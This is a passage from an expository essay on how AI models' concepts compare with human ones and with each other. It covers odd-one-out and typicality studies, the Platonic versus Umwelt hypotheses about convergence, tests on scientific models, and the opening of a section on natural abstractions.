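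## How models and people sort the same things

Researchers can't read vectors out of a person, so they compare people with models by what each does with the same items. In one test, people and models each pick the odd one out of three things. Researchers also compare groups of a model's vectors with human categories, and check whether the model, like people, treats a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin.

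### The odd one out

Most of these studies use THINGS, a database with pictures of 1,854 objects. People looked at three pictures at a time and chose the one least like the other two, and researchers have collected 4.7 million such choices. Whether people pair two objects can depend on the third. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes an early part of the collection, gives the example of a tomato and milk. People may pair them if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk has more in common with wine than with a tomato.

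To find a model's odd one out, researchers usually calculate how similar each pair of vectors is and pick the object left out of the most similar pair. Guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. People disagree with one another, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of the choices in THINGS.

Such a score can hide disagreements within a group, as the six invented items from the previous section show. The three animals and three vehicles form 20 possible sets of three. In 18 of them, two items come from one group and the third from the other, and both models leave out the third. The models disagree on the other two sets, which contain only animals or only vehicles. Given the three animals, the image model leaves out the cat and the text model leaves out the wolf. The models therefore agree on 90% of the sets but on neither of the two that test distinctions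 within a group. Random sets of three from 1,854 objects also seldom contain three animals or three vehicles.

### The dimensions behind the choices

Researchers can also ask which properties explain the choices. They give each object $i$ a list of weights $x_i$, one for each of several dimensions, and adjust the weights until they predict the choices well. The predicted probability of pairing $i$ with $j$ and leaving out $k$ is

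$$p(i,j \mid k) = \frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

The weights cannot be negative, and the method pushes most of them to zero, so a few properties describe each object. For people, *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports dimensions such as "red", "round" and "animal-related".

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million choices from AI models, which *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies as ChatGPT-3.5 and the multimodal Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The choices yielded 66 stable dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. The dimensions also matched activity in brain regions that respond selectively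 to faces, bodies or places. Xinhua (2025) reports that multimodal models' choices were closer to people's. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

This is good evidence that the models organise everyday objects along broadly human lines, but weaker evidence that any one dimension is a human concept. The method favours dimensions that people find easy to interpret. People usually interpret a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it, but two dimensions can share those objects and differ on the rest.

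Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found this in VGG-16, an older vision network trained to classify photographs. They collected 20 million of its odd-one-out choices among 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and derived 70 dimensions from them, compared with 68 for people. One of the network's dimensions looked animal-related and correlated strongly with the human animal dimension. But some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high.

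Mahner and colleagues found the difference only when they searched for pictures that scored high on a dimension for people and low for the network, or the reverse. They had already used two of the usual tools for interpreting networks, highlighting the parts of a picture that raised a dimension's score and generating new pictures to raise it as far as possible. Both methods had seemed to confirm the labels that people had given the dimensions.

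Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about meaning, such as whether something is food. More of VGG-16's dimensions were about appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captions. Overall, the similarities between objects in VGG-16 correlated at 0.55 with those in people.

Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which ones each choice depended on. In a sizeable share of cases, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons. Suppose the objects are a strawberry, a cherry and a hammer. A person may leave out the hammer because the others are fruit, while a network may leave it out because the others are red. Their choices on this set can't reveal the difference, but if a lime replaces the cherry and a red ball replaces the hammer, the person leaves out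 the ball and the network leaves out the lime.

Part of the visual bias may come from the task, which doesn't specify what kind of similarity to consider. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes a version that does specify it. Some participants judged by appearance, others by what the objects are and do, and others by where one would find them. A person in the first group might well pair the strawberry with the red ball. The original task therefore shows which properties people favour without such instructions, but they can also use others.

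Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision model's training data and objective affected its agreement with people much more than its size and design, which had essentially no effect. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* isolates the objective by comparing networks with the same design, training images and random starting point. Some learned to assign category labels, and others to reproduce a language model's embeddings. The second group matched people's similarity judgments better, perhaps because a label records a picture's category but not how categories relate.

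### Training models towards human judgments

If the objective matters this much, it could include human judgments. The 4.7 million human choices in THINGS are few by the standards of machine learning, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used them to train a teacher model that could produce more. They learned a linear transformation that made a large vision model's similarities fit the choices. The teacher then matched 61.7% of people's choices, close to the ceiling of 66.7%. They used it to generate AligNet, a much larger set of artificial judgments about other photographs, and trained several vision models further on that set.

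To test the results, the researchers collected new human choices at three levels. The coarse sets contained objects from broadly different categories, and the fine sets contained objects from a single category. In the boundary sets, people had to judge where one category ends and another begins.

| Level | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
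| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The trained models could score higher than the rate at which people agree with one another because the majority's choice counted as correct, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

Before the extra training, most models recognised category boundaries well, but the weakest was barely above chance on the coarse sets. One model placed pictures of lizards near pictures of plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds before the training, and near other animals afterwards. A model can evidently identify pictures of lizards without grouping them with other animals.

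The training also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. On the coarse sets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models had before the training, or slightly better. Learning from language as well as pictures had therefore not closed the gap.

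The models also improved at tasks that involve no similarity judgments, which suggests that the training reorganised their representations in a useful way and didn't only teach them to imitate the test. When they had to learn a new class from a single labelled picture, they did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify and people usually don't, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. But people chose the classes in these tests too, which favours a more human arrangement. The tests also can't show whether the training removed distinctions that people don't make.

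### Categories and typical members

Psychologists in the 1970s asked people how good an example of its category each item was. People rated an orange a very typical fruit and a squash a less typical one. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three of these studies, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. Together the studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers then took vectors for the same words from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They could not include closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude because they had no access to those models' vectors.

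They first sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, which keeps each vector close to the average of its group. They then compared these groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The score averaged about 0.45 for the input embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

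The figure for input embeddings is doubtful because the paper's model-by-model table lists no value above 0.29 and several close to zero. Choosing the best layer also favours models with more layers, as it did in the comparisons between models. The broad agreement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

To measure typicality, Shani and colleagues computed the angle between each item's vector and the vector for its category's name. They counted "robin" as more typical than "penguin" in a model if its vector was closer to the vector for "bird". The table shows the rank correlation between this measure and human ratings for some of the models, using input embeddings.

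| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP (text part) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The layers that best separated the categories usually did even worse. BERT-large's correlation on the first data set fell from 0.38 to −0.12. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but largely miss their internal structure.

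The method may explain much of this. Word2Vec, from 2013, gives each word a single vector based on the words around it, and it is unlikely to contain more knowledge of birds than Llama 3.1. A more likely explanation is that Word2Vec's training makes the vectors of related words point in similar directions, while a large language model can store the same relation in a form that the angle between vectors doesn't reveal.

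Even a real difference in typicality doesn't necessarily mean a difference in the category's boundary. Someone who grew up among penguins may find them very typical birds and still agree with everyone else about what is a bird. An instruction to count the birds in a photograph depends on the boundary, while an instruction to draw a bird depends more on typicality.

### Compression and lost detail

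Shani and colleagues also asked how efficiently a set of categories summarises its items. A few large categories are simple but ignore many differences, while many small ones preserve detail but take more information to specify. For a set of items $X$ divided into groups $c$, their measure is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}|c|\log_2|c|}_{\text{complexity}} \;+\; \beta\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2}_{\text{distortion}}$$

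The complexity is the number of bits one learns about an item's identity from its group. The distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the average vector of its group, $\bar e_c$. $\beta$ sets how much distortion counts, and the study used $\beta=1$. A lower $\mathcal{L}$ means a more efficient summary.

The image model's vectors for the six invented items give these values:

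| Groups | Complexity | Distortion | $\mathcal{L}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 0 | 29.67 | 29.67 |
| Pets (dog, cat) and everything else | 0.92 | 16.67 | 17.58 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1 | 4.67 | 5.67 |
| Each item alone | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |

The models' clusters had a lower $\mathcal{L}$ than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues take this to mean that language models compress aggressively, whereas people accept some inefficiency to get richer concepts that help them reason flexibly.

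The measure doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Calculating distortion requires vectors, and the human data contain only categories and ratings, so the vectors have to come from a model. K-means then looks for the groups with the least distortion among those same vectors. Human categories would be unlikely to score better than these groups, even if they were ideal for human purposes. "Pets" is a good category for someone buying animal food, but it scores badly in the table because the image model places the dog next to the wolf.

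The result also depends on the scale of the vectors. Dividing them all by ten leaves every angle and nearest neighbour unchanged but makes the distortion a hundred times smaller. Of the four groupings, putting all six items together would then be the best and keeping each item separate the worst. Comparing $\mathcal{L}$ between models therefore means little unless their vectors have a common scale. Among 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between $\mathcal{L}$ and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

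On a different measure, human categories look efficient. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky studied colour vocabularies, which trade off complexity against how much a listener learns about the colour from a word. Human languages come close to the best possible trade-off, some with simple vocabularies and others with complex ones. Imel and Zaslavsky gave language models random colour vocabularies to learn and pass on over many rounds. The models made them steadily more efficient, as people do. But only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of human solutions, and the other models ended up with simple vocabularies.

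### Different ways of asking

The same model can look more or less human depending on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compares three ways of measuring how similar people and a model judge things to be: listing their features, picking the odd one out and rating pairs. The table shows how much of the variance in the human distances each set of model answers explained.

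| Model's task | Human feature lists | Human odd-one-out choices | Human pair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Odd one out | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Rating pairs | 32% | 14% | 51% |

A researcher who had only the pair ratings would have concluded that the model's concepts were quite unlike ours, but the other two tasks produced a fairly human arrangement. The rating task might be at fault. But people's answers were consistent across all three tasks, and the paper takes the model's inconsistency to be a real difference. If so, the model may have had no single arrangement of the items that a better test could reveal.

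Recent studies that ask models directly also cast doubt on the idea that they lack a sense of typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports what 105 models answered when they had to name one member of a category. When asked for a tree, they answered "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% of people's first answers. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people, but it made up only 3 of 828 model answers. The models almost always gave an answer that some person had also given, but they gave the most common answer far more often than people did.

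This was not a matched experiment, and the models learned from much of the same text, so they are less independent than 105 people would be. It also tests only the top of the ranking. A model could name an oak every time and still rank the less typical trees differently from people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that models' word associations were also less varied than those of 100 people, even when the researchers made the models' answers more random. The models with the least variety generally gave the most typical human associations.

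Using typicality in conversation seems harder. If someone says "Hey, guess what, Anna paid for her lunch", a listener may infer that Anna usually doesn't. *Hey, guess what* (2026) tested 28 combinations of language model and prompt for such inferences. People inferred from some remarks that an event was typical and from others that it was unusual. Only six combinations reliably produced both kinds of inference, and four of those used larger models that reasoned step by step before answering.

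### Adding 36 and 59

Nearly all these tests concern everyday things such as birds, fruit and furniture. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that machines are most likely to share our concepts of such things. A weak system may sort dogs from other things by some confused mixture of features, but the best way to predict what people call a dog may be to use the features people use. People keep replacing theoretical concepts with more useful ones, however, so close agreement about robins and chairs is poor evidence of agreement about physics or mathematics.

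Arithmetic allows another comparison, because everyone agrees on the right answers and researchers can look at how a model gets them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The network uses several paths at once. One estimates the sum at roughly 92, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit is 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

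When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without them. The tracing method captures only part of the model's computation and can introduce errors, so the traced steps are an incomplete account. They still show that a model can misdescribe how it reached a correct answer.

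The unfamiliar steps don't show that Claude has a different concept of addition. A person with an abacus and a person with a pencil also follow different steps, and both are adding. Claude also uses the feature that combines a 6 with a 9 where there is no plus sign. In tables of astronomical measurements, it adds a duration to a starting time, and in citations, it adds a journal's volume number to the year before the journal was founded. This wide use is better evidence of a general concept of addition than any number of correct answers to similar sums.

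The steps affect which mistakes are likely. If the estimate were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be off by ten. Someone who knew only Claude's explanation would look for the mistake in the carrying, a step the researchers did not find.

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studies general statements about kinds of things, such as "birds fly", which people may accept even when many members of the kind are exceptions. A model can agree with people about these statements without reaching its judgments in the same way. The study therefore asks models which factors influence their judgments. It then shifts the models' internal activity along the direction for each factor to test whether the judgments change as that factor would predict.

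## Why representations agree: one reality or shared conditions

Separately trained models agree on broad categories, and they sort everyday objects much as people do. One main explanation is that the models all describe the same world, and good descriptions of one world tend to resemble each other. The other is that the models developed under similar conditions, most importantly by training on data that people made. These explanations predict much the same thing for today's models, but different things for systems that learn from other data or for other purposes. They therefore also differ in how far they suggest we can count on an AI system to share human concepts.

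### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, gave three reasons why training should make models' representations alike. One is that each new task a model learns rules out some representations. Many are good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer also help a model to recognise breeds, judge distances and answer questions about what animals eat. Learning to predict text amounts to learning many tasks at once, so comparatively few representations should work for language models.

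Size also affects how closely models agree, because a small model may be unable to reach the best representation. Two small models then settle on different approximations of it, while two large ones can both find it. But a larger network could also fit the same data in needlessly complicated ways, which would make large models less alike. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple solutions, because developers often add a penalty for complexity and networks lean towards simplicity even without one. They expect this bias to grow with size.

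These pressures could still allow more than one representation. In the example of the box, one agent tracks the coin and another tracks whether the box "matches". Both can distinguish all four states, so both can answer any question about the box. But if most tasks depend on the coin, an agent with limited computing power does better to track the coin directly than to work it out each time. Which ontology works better for such an agent therefore depends on the tasks it faces.

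### What a contrastive learner converges on

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that these reasons explain why agreement might grow, but not why it exists at all. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument comes closer to explaining that. It describes a simplified world consisting of a sequence of separate events. A model receives only observations of these events, such as pictures or words. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ occur close together in time, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be how often each occurs overall.

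A *contrastive learner* receives pairs of observations. Some occurred close together, and the training procedure drew the others at random. The learner has to tell which pairs are which. If a share $q$ of the pairs really occurred together, Bayes' rule gives the odds for any one pair:

$$\frac{P(\text{together}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{random}\mid a,b)}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

The learner gives each observation a vector $f$, and training pushes the inner product of two vectors towards the logarithm of these odds. At the best solution,

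$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}_{\text{PMI}(a,b)}+c$$

where $c$ is the same for every pair. PMI stands for *pointwise mutual information*. It is positive if two observations occur together more often than chance would produce, and negative if they do so less often.

The last step goes from observations to events. Huh and colleagues assume that observation is *bijective*, which means that each event produces exactly one observation and no two events produce the same one. Nothing gets lost, so two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events behind them, and so do two captions. If $x$ is the picture and $y$ the caption of an event $z$, then

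$$f_X(x_a)\cdot f_X(x_b)-c_X=\text{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=f_Y(y_a)\cdot f_Y(y_b)-c_Y$$

An image model and a text model would therefore assign the same similarity to any two events, apart from a constant, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

An invented world with four events shows how much depends on the assumption. Out of every 64 ordered pairs of nearby events, sunrise comes first 16 times: 8 times with another sunrise, 6 times with breakfast, and once each with sunset and supper. The other events follow the same pattern, with sunset and supper as the other close pair. Captions name all four events. Photographs show which meal is which, but sunrise and sunset both appear as a low sun. With logarithms to base 2, the PMI values are:

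| Pair | Captions | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sunrise and breakfast | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Sunrise and supper | −2.00 | −0.19 |

The text model places sunrise much closer to breakfast than to supper. The image model places a low sun equally close to both, and a bigger network or more photographs of this kind would not change that. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover such cases, so they expect the information that two inputs share to limit how closely the models agree.

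Even detailed captions would not fully restore the assumption, because people choose which events to record, and this reporting bias makes frequencies in text differ from those in the world. The proof also assumes contrastive learners with unlimited data, whereas most language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that next-token models learn similar co-occurrence relations, and they present their result as only one candidate for what models converge on.

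They also tested the idea on real data. They counted which colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, calculated the PMI for each pair, and arranged the colours so that pairs with higher PMI were closer together. This arrangement roughly matched the one in human colour perception and the one they obtained from two language models' vectors for colour words. Colour is a favourable case because a few dimensions describe it well, but the result shows that simple co-occurrence in pictures and in text can lead to similar arrangements.

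### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue instead that what a system represents depends on the constraints under which it develops, so two systems agree to the extent that their constraints overlap. For an animal, these constraints include its surroundings, its senses, what its body can do, its goals and the energy available to it. For a network, they include the architecture, the training data and the objective.

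More detail is not always better under such constraints. Human vision is sharp only near the centre of the visual field, and processing the whole field that sharply would require a brain about ten times larger. An animal escapes a charging predator more reliably by reacting quickly to a blur than by waiting for a sharp image. Likewise, a network that identifies dog breeds and one that finds tumours detect different features, but neither is the better model of the world.

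The hypothesis allows for representations that nearly all systems share. Sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can each reveal a solid obstacle, so most animals may well represent obstacles. Light-sensitive cells evolved several times independently. Bosch and colleagues attribute such cases to overlapping needs rather than progress towards a single best model.

Their evidence comes from species, individuals and networks. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that act as a star compass, mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor compared with three in people, and migratory birds sense the Earth's magnetic field. Even species that evolved in overlapping environments represent things differently. These examples count against the idea that all successful animals converge on one representation, but Huh and colleagues make a narrower claim. Their argument covers systems that perform well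 on many tasks, whereas the moth's compass is a specialised solution. They also accept that systems with different information may differ, and the compass uses a specialised sense.

Differences between people are more relevant, since most people have similar senses and deal with a wide range of tasks. People from different cultures can experience different visual illusions, and long experience with reading, cars or Pokémon may produce brain regions specialised for them. Bosch and colleagues also mention the photograph of a dress whose colours viewers saw very differently. The effects of experience fit their hypothesis well, but it's less clear that either way of seeing the dress is an adaptation to anything.

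Most conventionally trained image models rely more on texture to recognise objects, while people rely more on overall shape. Better performance doesn't always make a model more similar to the brain. Bosch and colleagues add that networks can differ even when only their random starting parameters are different. This last result fits their argument poorly, because two such networks have the same architecture, data and objective. Their constraints overlap almost completely, so the remaining differences look more like the noise that the Platonic hypothesis allows for.

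### Shrinking differences or lasting clusters

If there is one best representation, a difference between two models is an error in at least one of them, and it should shrink as both improve. Strong models should become alike, while weak models make different errors. Bosch and colleagues instead expect lasting, systematic differences wherever constraints differ. Models developed under similar conditions should form a cluster, and a new model trained under those conditions should join it.

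Bosch and colleagues connect this to an old dispute about what a model of the world is for. A *realist* holds that the world has a structure independent of any observer and that a good model mirrors it, so there is a single target. A *pragmatist* holds that a good model keeps the differences that matter for a system's goals, so several quite different models can be equally good. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and what it can do to catch it, but it doesn't need to simulate every particle. Bosch and colleagues prefer the pragmatist view because it is closer to how neuroscientists work, but they do not try to settle which philosophy is correct.

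The measured representations of text and image models look more like clusters. Koepke and colleagues found close agreement within each modality, even on fine detail, and a gap between the modalities that longer captions did not close. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement separately trained models reliably reach. By contrast, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in the overall structure of representations as well as in local neighbourhoods, although the convergence weakens as the test requires closer agreement on distances. These results don't settle the question, because captions and pictures carry different information and both hypotheses allow that to cause a gap.

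The Umwelt hypothesis is also hard to refute as it stands. Its supporters can explain any agreement by overlapping constraints and any difference by constraints that don't overlap. If two systems look very different but still agree, as the separately evolved light-sensitive cells do, supporters can say that the constraints overlap at a deeper level. To make a prediction that could fail, they would have to measure how much the constraints overlap before measuring how much the systems agree.

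### One species' records

Nearly all the models in these comparisons learned from material that people made. People took the photographs, mostly where people live, and named the categories. Bosch and colleagues point out that common network designs also borrow ideas from human vision, and Huh and colleagues list researchers' preference for human-like systems as a possible cause of convergence. Researchers may therefore have sampled a single cluster of similar representations and mistaken it for the only one.

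Recording equipment narrows the sample further. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* notes that ordinary cameras capture roughly the wavelengths that human eyes detect, JPEG compression discards detail that people tend not to notice, and audio formats suit human hearing. A text model and an image model therefore both learn from records of the world as humans perceive it.

Dragons illustrate how human habits alone could produce agreement between models. According to the same paper, text models in English and Portuguese and models of images will all place dragons near serpents and monsters. This agreement comes from what people write and draw, since there are no dragons to cause it. Agreement between models is therefore not enough to show that something exists, though this example doesn't show that agreement about dogs has the same source.

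### Tests further from human life

To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could train two groups of models from scratch, one on ordinary text and photographs and the other on recordings that depend less on human senses and interests, such as echolocation or chemical signals. They would then make both groups larger and more capable, and compare their representations of the same events. If the two groups' representations converged, that would favour the Platonic hypothesis. If representations converged within each group but the difference between the groups remained, that would favour the Umwelt hypothesis.

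The test items would have to be familiar to both groups. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that measured agreement depends on the inputs as well as the models, and that little meaningful agreement can be expected on inputs far from the training data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests using simulated worlds, whose underlying structure researchers know and control. In a simulation, two groups could receive complete information about the same events but learn different tasks. A lasting gap would then come from their tasks rather than from missing information.

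*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some read molecules as strings of characters, and others receive the positions of atoms in space. On small molecules, the best agreement between these two types was higher than any that Huh and colleagues had found between text and images. The strings leave out the three-dimensional shape, but the molecules in this test were all close to their most stable shape, so the strings carried most of the relevant information. Agreement was thus higher where the inputs came closer to being lossless, as Huh and colleagues would expect.

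Among materials models, those that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of the most accurate model, while weak models differed from one another. Both results fit the Platonic hypothesis, but the models also clustered by training data. Two models with different designs and the same data were more alike than two with the same design and different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues regard it as stuck in a local optimum, because a rival did much better on a more varied set of molecules. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, it may instead suit a narrower niche.

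The models then processed larger and more complex molecules, unlike those most of them had trained on. Almost all performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The representations now clustered by model design instead of by training data. Models can therefore agree because their representations all leave out the same information, so when agreement scores are high on unfamiliar inputs, researchers also need to check how much information the representations contain.

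*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on telescope images of galaxies and on spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Most of the models had learned from everyday images or from images and text. Simple probes could read a galaxy's mass, rate of star formation and redshift (an indicator of distance) from the models' vectors, generally more accurately for larger models. Models that encoded more of this physics also shared more nearest neighbours, but they did not agree more on a global measure. This matches the revision by Gröger and colleagues, who found that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items.

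People's descriptions of galaxies are unlikely to explain this, since most of the models had learned little or nothing about galaxies. But the models may have applied the same habits from everyday photographs, and the researchers had converted the telescope data into three-colour pictures to suit them. Specformer is the most telling case because it learned from spectra and had never received an ordinary photograph. The neighbourhoods in spectra and in telescope images also matched better where models encoded more physics. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026) analyses the same data layer by layer and distinguishes agreement between vectors from agreement about physics.

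Neither study is the full test, because scientists chose the molecules and galaxies, built the instruments and defined the quantities to predict. Many of the materials models also learned the same task. The results do show that convergence extends beyond everyday objects, and that training data still affect the models' representations even when the subject is physics.

### Do relations between items show what they represent?

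Several philosophical replies in 2026 accept that models agree but question what Huh and colleagues conclude from it. *Reality and Practice* argues that their mathematics describes only relations between items, and that the result it converges on is a statistic of how often those items occur together. On this reading, the equations do not require Plato's ideal reality. Drawing on the later Wittgenstein, the paper describes categories as useful summaries held together by overlapping resemblances. In its account, words and pictures match because people use both in the same practices, and since these practices change, what models converge on would change too.

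In the four-event world, swapping sunrise with sunset and breakfast with supper leaves every PMI value the same, so you can't tell from the values which event is which. Real data are less symmetrical, and sometimes the relations are enough to identify things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched image categories to words using only the similarities within each modality, without any captioned examples. Their method classified 51.1% of pictures correctly in a ten-class test, where guessing would get 10%. Koepke and colleagues caution that such results come from restricted collections and don't scale to real-world data.

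*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) traces part of the dispute to two senses of "representation". Engineers use the word for any internal encoding a model can use. Philosophers usually mean a state that is about something and can therefore be wrong about it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed why correlation is not enough for this second sense. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. The correlations are the same whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or correctly represents "dog, or horse in poor light".

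The "@@" illusion in Claude's line counter raised the same problem, since it could be an error about line length or a correct count of something slightly different. Measures of agreement can't show which it is, because two models could share the same ambiguous state. Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends on its function, including how the rest of the system uses it. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version, a system can acquire such functions through learning, so a network doesn't need an evolutionary history to have them. These theories call for detailed research on mechanisms, such as the intervention on Claude's line count.

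*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates five claims: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. The paper defends only the first and rejects the last. It borrows the philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of "grue", which means green if observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. Someone who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so which concept seems simpler depends on the concepts one starts with. The "matching" agent likewise needs a formula to define the coin. Even if every model used the concept "green", this would not prove that the concept is fundamental.

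### The case for convergence

Most of these objections don't rule out the more modest claim that capable models approach a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data. Landau and Keren acknowledge that Huh and colleagues can be read as making this claim, which leaves open the nature of the reality behind the data. Huh and colleagues say that an "event" in their derivation may be just an index for observations, with no further physical meaning. People who want a machine to share their concept of a coin don't need that concept to be fundamental.

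The human origin of the data is also only a limited objection to the one-reality explanation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* traces agreement to things that occur together, which people therefore experience together and then write about or photograph together. People mention lightning alongside thunder because storms produce both. People select and distort what they record, but the data still carry structure that nobody invented. Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that children born blind who later gain sight quickly learn to match the shapes they see to those they know by touch. This is expected if both senses carry information about the same objects, although both are also human senses.

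The two hypotheses may predict the same thing for general-purpose systems. Systems that take in many kinds of data and perform many tasks share more constraints with each other, so the Umwelt hypothesis also implies that they should become more alike. The continuing trend that Herbst and colleagues found with informative captions fits both hypotheses. Bosch and colleagues concede that one enormous model might someday combine all Umwelten, but they expect it would still need a way to select what is relevant to a given situation. So two systems with the same information could still differ in which distinctions they use.

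If this answer is right, systems that learn about ordinary objects in rich and varied ways will probably agree widely about them. Agreement is less certain for concepts that depend on human needs, such as a tidy room or a fair price, because a system with other goals might have no use for them. It is also unclear how much of the present agreement would survive a change in training. A model that learned from chemical sensors and its own experiments should still arrive at many familiar concepts if the agreement comes mainly from the structure of the world. But if it comes mainly from human records, the agreement could weaken as developers replace those records with other data, even while the models become more capable.

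## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Experiments can show how far today's models agree, but only a theorem could guarantee that a future system will share a given concept. Any such theorem has to address the fact that two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made well known. The agent that tracks the coin and the agent that tracks whether the box "matches" are a small example, since their predictions wouldn't reveal which ontology each has.

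In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another agent's despite ontology mismatch. They note that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear it. Huh and colleagues found that separately trained networks also converge to some extent. These observations don't explain which concepts will converge or why.

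### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem grew out of AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. The *Natural Abstraction* page on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this research, gives the hypothesis in its original wording, which combines three claims.

Wentworth claims that most systems can be summarized compactly, because the information that matters far away from a system is much smaller than a full description of it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but predicting the machine around it requires little more than the gear's size, position and speed of rotation. Wentworth also claims that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people already use.

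Each claim could be false even if the others were true. The world might allow several equally good summaries, and different minds might settle on different ones. Or AI systems might all converge on the same concepts while people lack some of them. LessWrong describes the summaries as "exactly" the concepts that people typically use. In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth makes the weaker claim that most human concepts work this way, which leaves room for some that other minds would have no reason to form.

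### Mediation and redundancy

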